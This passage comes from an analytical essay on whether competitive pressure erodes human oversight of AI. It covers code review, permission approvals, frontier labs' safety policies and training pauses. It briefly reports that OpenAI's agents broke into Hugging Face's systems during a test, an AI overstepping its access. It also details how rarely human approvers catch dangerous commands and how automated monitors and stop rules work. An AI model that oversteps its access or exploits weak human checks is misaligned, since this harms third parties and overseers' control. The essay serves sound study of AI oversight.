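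The decline in human review does not show that organizations copied each other. They all gained access to similar tools at about the same time, so each could have cut review without watching its competitors. It would be evidence of copying if organizations cut review soon after a close rival did, and more often than organizations with the same tools whose rivals had not cut it.

Other studies differ on how closely people review AI's work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects close without explicit review. Those from contributors with little stake in the project are approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents attract more comments than those from people, and interprets this as more active engagement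 by reviewers. A study by He and colleagues also found about 9 per cent more human comments on AI-written pull requests, after adjusting for size and author.

These findings are compatible, because reviewers may discuss some AI-written changes at length while many others get no review at all. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers wrote about half of all comments, so counting those comments would greatly exaggerate how much attention people gave the changes.

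### Whether less review pays

Unless organizations actually gain something by reviewing less, every version of the competitive argument rests only on managers' hopes. He and colleagues looked for a decline in quality and found little. Developers merged 85 per cent of pull requests, down slightly from 91, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones also fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

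If human reviewers had been catching many serious mistakes, we would expect more changes to need undoing when there was less human review. Perhaps they caught few, or the automated reviewers caught the same ones. The mistakes could also take longer to appear, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. As long as the figures stay this good, reinforcement would favour keeping the new arrangement.

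Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the gains from AI coding tools in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, developers recorded 180 per cent more changes to code. But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases, the finished versions that users can install.

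Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing pull requests and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model shows how strongly this limits output. Let X be the amount of code, H the work that people get through at the later stages and Y the finished output, all equal to 1 at the start. If code and human work have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

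Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

| Code (X) | Human stages (H) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 2 | 2.27 |

Once AI has nearly tripled the amount of code, writing even more adds almost nothing to output, while doubling what gets through the human stages would raise output by more than 80 per cent. These figures give a manager a strong reason to shorten or replace human review. But the calculation assumes that hurried review is as good as careful review, and a manager would need to find out whether that is true.

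But more releases do not necessarily mean more customers. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose, but their total use in the three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. Many of the additional apps found hardly any users, either because they were poor or because people need time to discover them. Companies displace rivals by winning customers and revenue, so a company that drops review and releases more software gains no advantage if nobody uses the additional software. The marketplaces do not include software that companies buy from each other or build for themselves, where the gains might be larger.

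### Approvals that catch very little

Review happens after an AI system has written some code. Many tools also ask a person for permission before they act, which is closer to the human approval in the earlier examples. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, makes one such tool, Claude Code, a programming agent that can run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

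Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each session included one request to run a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Anthropic then ran the same commands past its automated check, which blocks actions it classifies as risky. The published totals imply the following results.

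| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers stopped 14 per cent of the dangerous commands and the automated check stopped 89 per cent. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed. This weakens one reason for keeping a person alongside an automated monitor, which is that the two may miss different things. The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests.

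Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the outcome. The testers were also not protecting their own work, and people might look harder at a command that could delete their own company's data. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that constant approval requests provide much protection. If approvers at work are no more careful than the testers, this is the case described earlier, in which displacement removes human approval no matter how dangerous the AI systems are.

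People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. According to Anthropic, when Claude presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39 per cent of the time, although some may just dislike the plan. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes Anthropic's earlier analysis of millions of interactions. Experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted Claude more often when something seemed wrong, a form of oversight they could use only while they were watching.

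In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Users can still choose manual approval, and Anthropic recommends that they review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. It reports that business users of the automated check submit about 25 per cent more pull requests. This figure may overstate the benefit, since Anthropic does not say it assigned users at random, and people with more work may be keener to avoid interruptions.

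Anthropic chose to change the default, and each customer chooses, sometimes passively, whether to accept it. Garner Health, for example, introduced the automated check for all 550 of its employees. A default can change practice in thousands of organizations within weeks without any of them studying a rival or losing a customer. It also leaves fewer organizations with manual approval, which reduces the variation that selection among organizations needs. If nearly everyone accepts the default, researchers will find it harder to learn whether organizations would have done better by keeping manual approval.

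### How AI developers respond to their rivals

Competition also affects the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Their safeguards cover how models are trained, tested and released, so these safeguards are only indirect evidence of whether a payments department will keep its human signatory. They are worth examining because two of the companies have stated in writing how they would respond to a less careful rival.

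In the first version of its policy on catastrophic risks, in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate protections in place first, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, no longer makes this promise unconditionally. It cites a collective action problem, in which a careful developer that paused while others went ahead would lose influence, and those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An Anthropic executive gave a similar reason in an interview quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

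The policy also states that this situation "has not yet arisen". By its own account, then, Anthropic changed its policy because of what it expected competitors to do, not because it was copying a rival that had profited from weaker safeguards or had lost customers through its promise. It made a deliberate choice in anticipation of competition, as a manager does when she removes human approval because she thinks her rivals are about to.

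Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, as long as it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If all competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying. Copying can therefore raise standards as well as lower them. Which effect it has depends on whether Anthropic can find out what its competitors are doing, and the company admits in the policy that it will often lack that information. Not every change has loosened the policy, since a later revision, in April, gave one of the company's oversight bodies more power over external reviews.

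OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from 2025, has a clause about rivals too. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it may act only if:

- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
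- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's

Under this clause, OpenAI would respond to what a rival has done, whereas Anthropic responded to what rivals might do. This would be a form of copying, with a limit that falls whenever the least careful rival gets worse. The first condition also becomes easier to satisfy once a rival has released a dangerous system, because one more such system adds less to the total risk. The clause shows that OpenAI planned for competition to weaken its safeguards in some circumstances, but not that competition has already done so.

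### Pauses that cost something

Events in the summer of 2026 pointed in the opposite direction. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI was also concerned that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be extremely good at hacking. In September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the highest level on the company's scale for this danger and needed stronger safeguards.

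OpenAI said the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays". Monitoring alone required extra computing equal to about 20 per cent of the computing it monitored. The monitoring is mostly automatic, but the system alerts staff when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. They are supposed to stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI therefore gave people a stronger role in stopping its AI systems while automating more of the checking.

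OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, confirms that the company was still pausing some training and holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and acknowledges that its requirements slow releases. A Greek news report from December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), adds that OpenAI said its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers had comparable standards. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any security incident.

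These cases show that a leading developer can slow down despite competition. They are much weaker evidence that such restraint can last. A large company can survive a few months' delay, and selection against companies that delay may take years. The estimate of the cost also comes from OpenAI itself. To check it, we would want to know whether customers moved to rivals during the delays and whether they came back.

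OpenAI's pause looks most like reinforcement, since the company changed its safeguards after a serious incident made their results unacceptable. Fear of lawsuits or regulators could also have contributed. If reinforcement was the main cause, the new safeguards may weaken after a long period without incidents. Anthropic's delay does not fit this explanation if, as the company says, no incident prompted it.

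OpenAI does not seem confident that companies can keep up this restraint alone. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed common standards, so that developers who take more precautions do not fall behind. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed agreed levels of capability. This is close to Critch's suggestion that somebody has to reduce the competitive pressure or help the competitors cooperate. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. OpenAI also wants to base them partly on how well a model predicts text, but this is hard to compare between developers, and outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. If companies cannot check each other's figures, they will find it hard to trust that everyone is observing the same limit.

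### Oversight that the law requires

A law can keep human oversight in place even where it brings no profit, since a company can't drop a compulsory practice just because a rival has. Voluntary policies can become legal duties, and GovAI notes that policies like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic thinks industry-wide safety would probably work best if third parties judged the arguments of all the leading developers.

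Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire or who gets credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The EU has postponed these duties, so they cannot explain why companies kept or dropped human oversight in the evidence from 2025 and 2026.

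The experiment with dangerous commands suggests that a law requiring only that a person approve every action could leave companies' employees no more attentive than the testers, in which case they would stop perhaps one dangerous action in seven. Every company the law covered would still appear to have human oversight. To make sure that oversight works, regulators would need to check what the approvers catch, for example by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as Anthropic did.

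### The missing record of closures

None of the findings above compares how often organizations with and without human oversight grow or close. The study by He and colleagues covered a single company, Demirer and colleagues followed developers and apps, and the training pauses involved two developers, both still in business. The evidence is therefore fairly good for deliberate choice, thin for copying and so far absent for displacement.

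The 224 organizations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* would be a useful starting point for a better test, because their review figures begin before AI agents were in use. Researchers could add each organization's revenue, its serious accidents and whether it closed. But a sample of prominent developers may leave out organizations that cut review early and failed before they became well known. Starting with every software company founded in a given year, as in the cohort studies described earlier, would be safer. Researchers would also have to measure what reviewers do, since a simple count doesn't distinguish silent approvals from careful reviews.

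Even a good study would need many organizations to settle the question. Suppose researchers follow 100 companies that operate without human approval for two years. If each has a 2 per cent chance of ruin per year, about 4 will fail, and if the chance is 6 per cent, about 12 will. The researchers could probably tell these cases apart. But yearly risks of 4 and 5 per cent would lead to about 8 and 10 failures, a difference that luck could easily produce. In the earlier example of faster growth against a chance of ruin, the break-even point was between 4 and 5 per cent. A study of this size could therefore identify a very dangerous practice or a fairly safe one, but it could not show whether the risk was just high enough to cancel the gain in speed.
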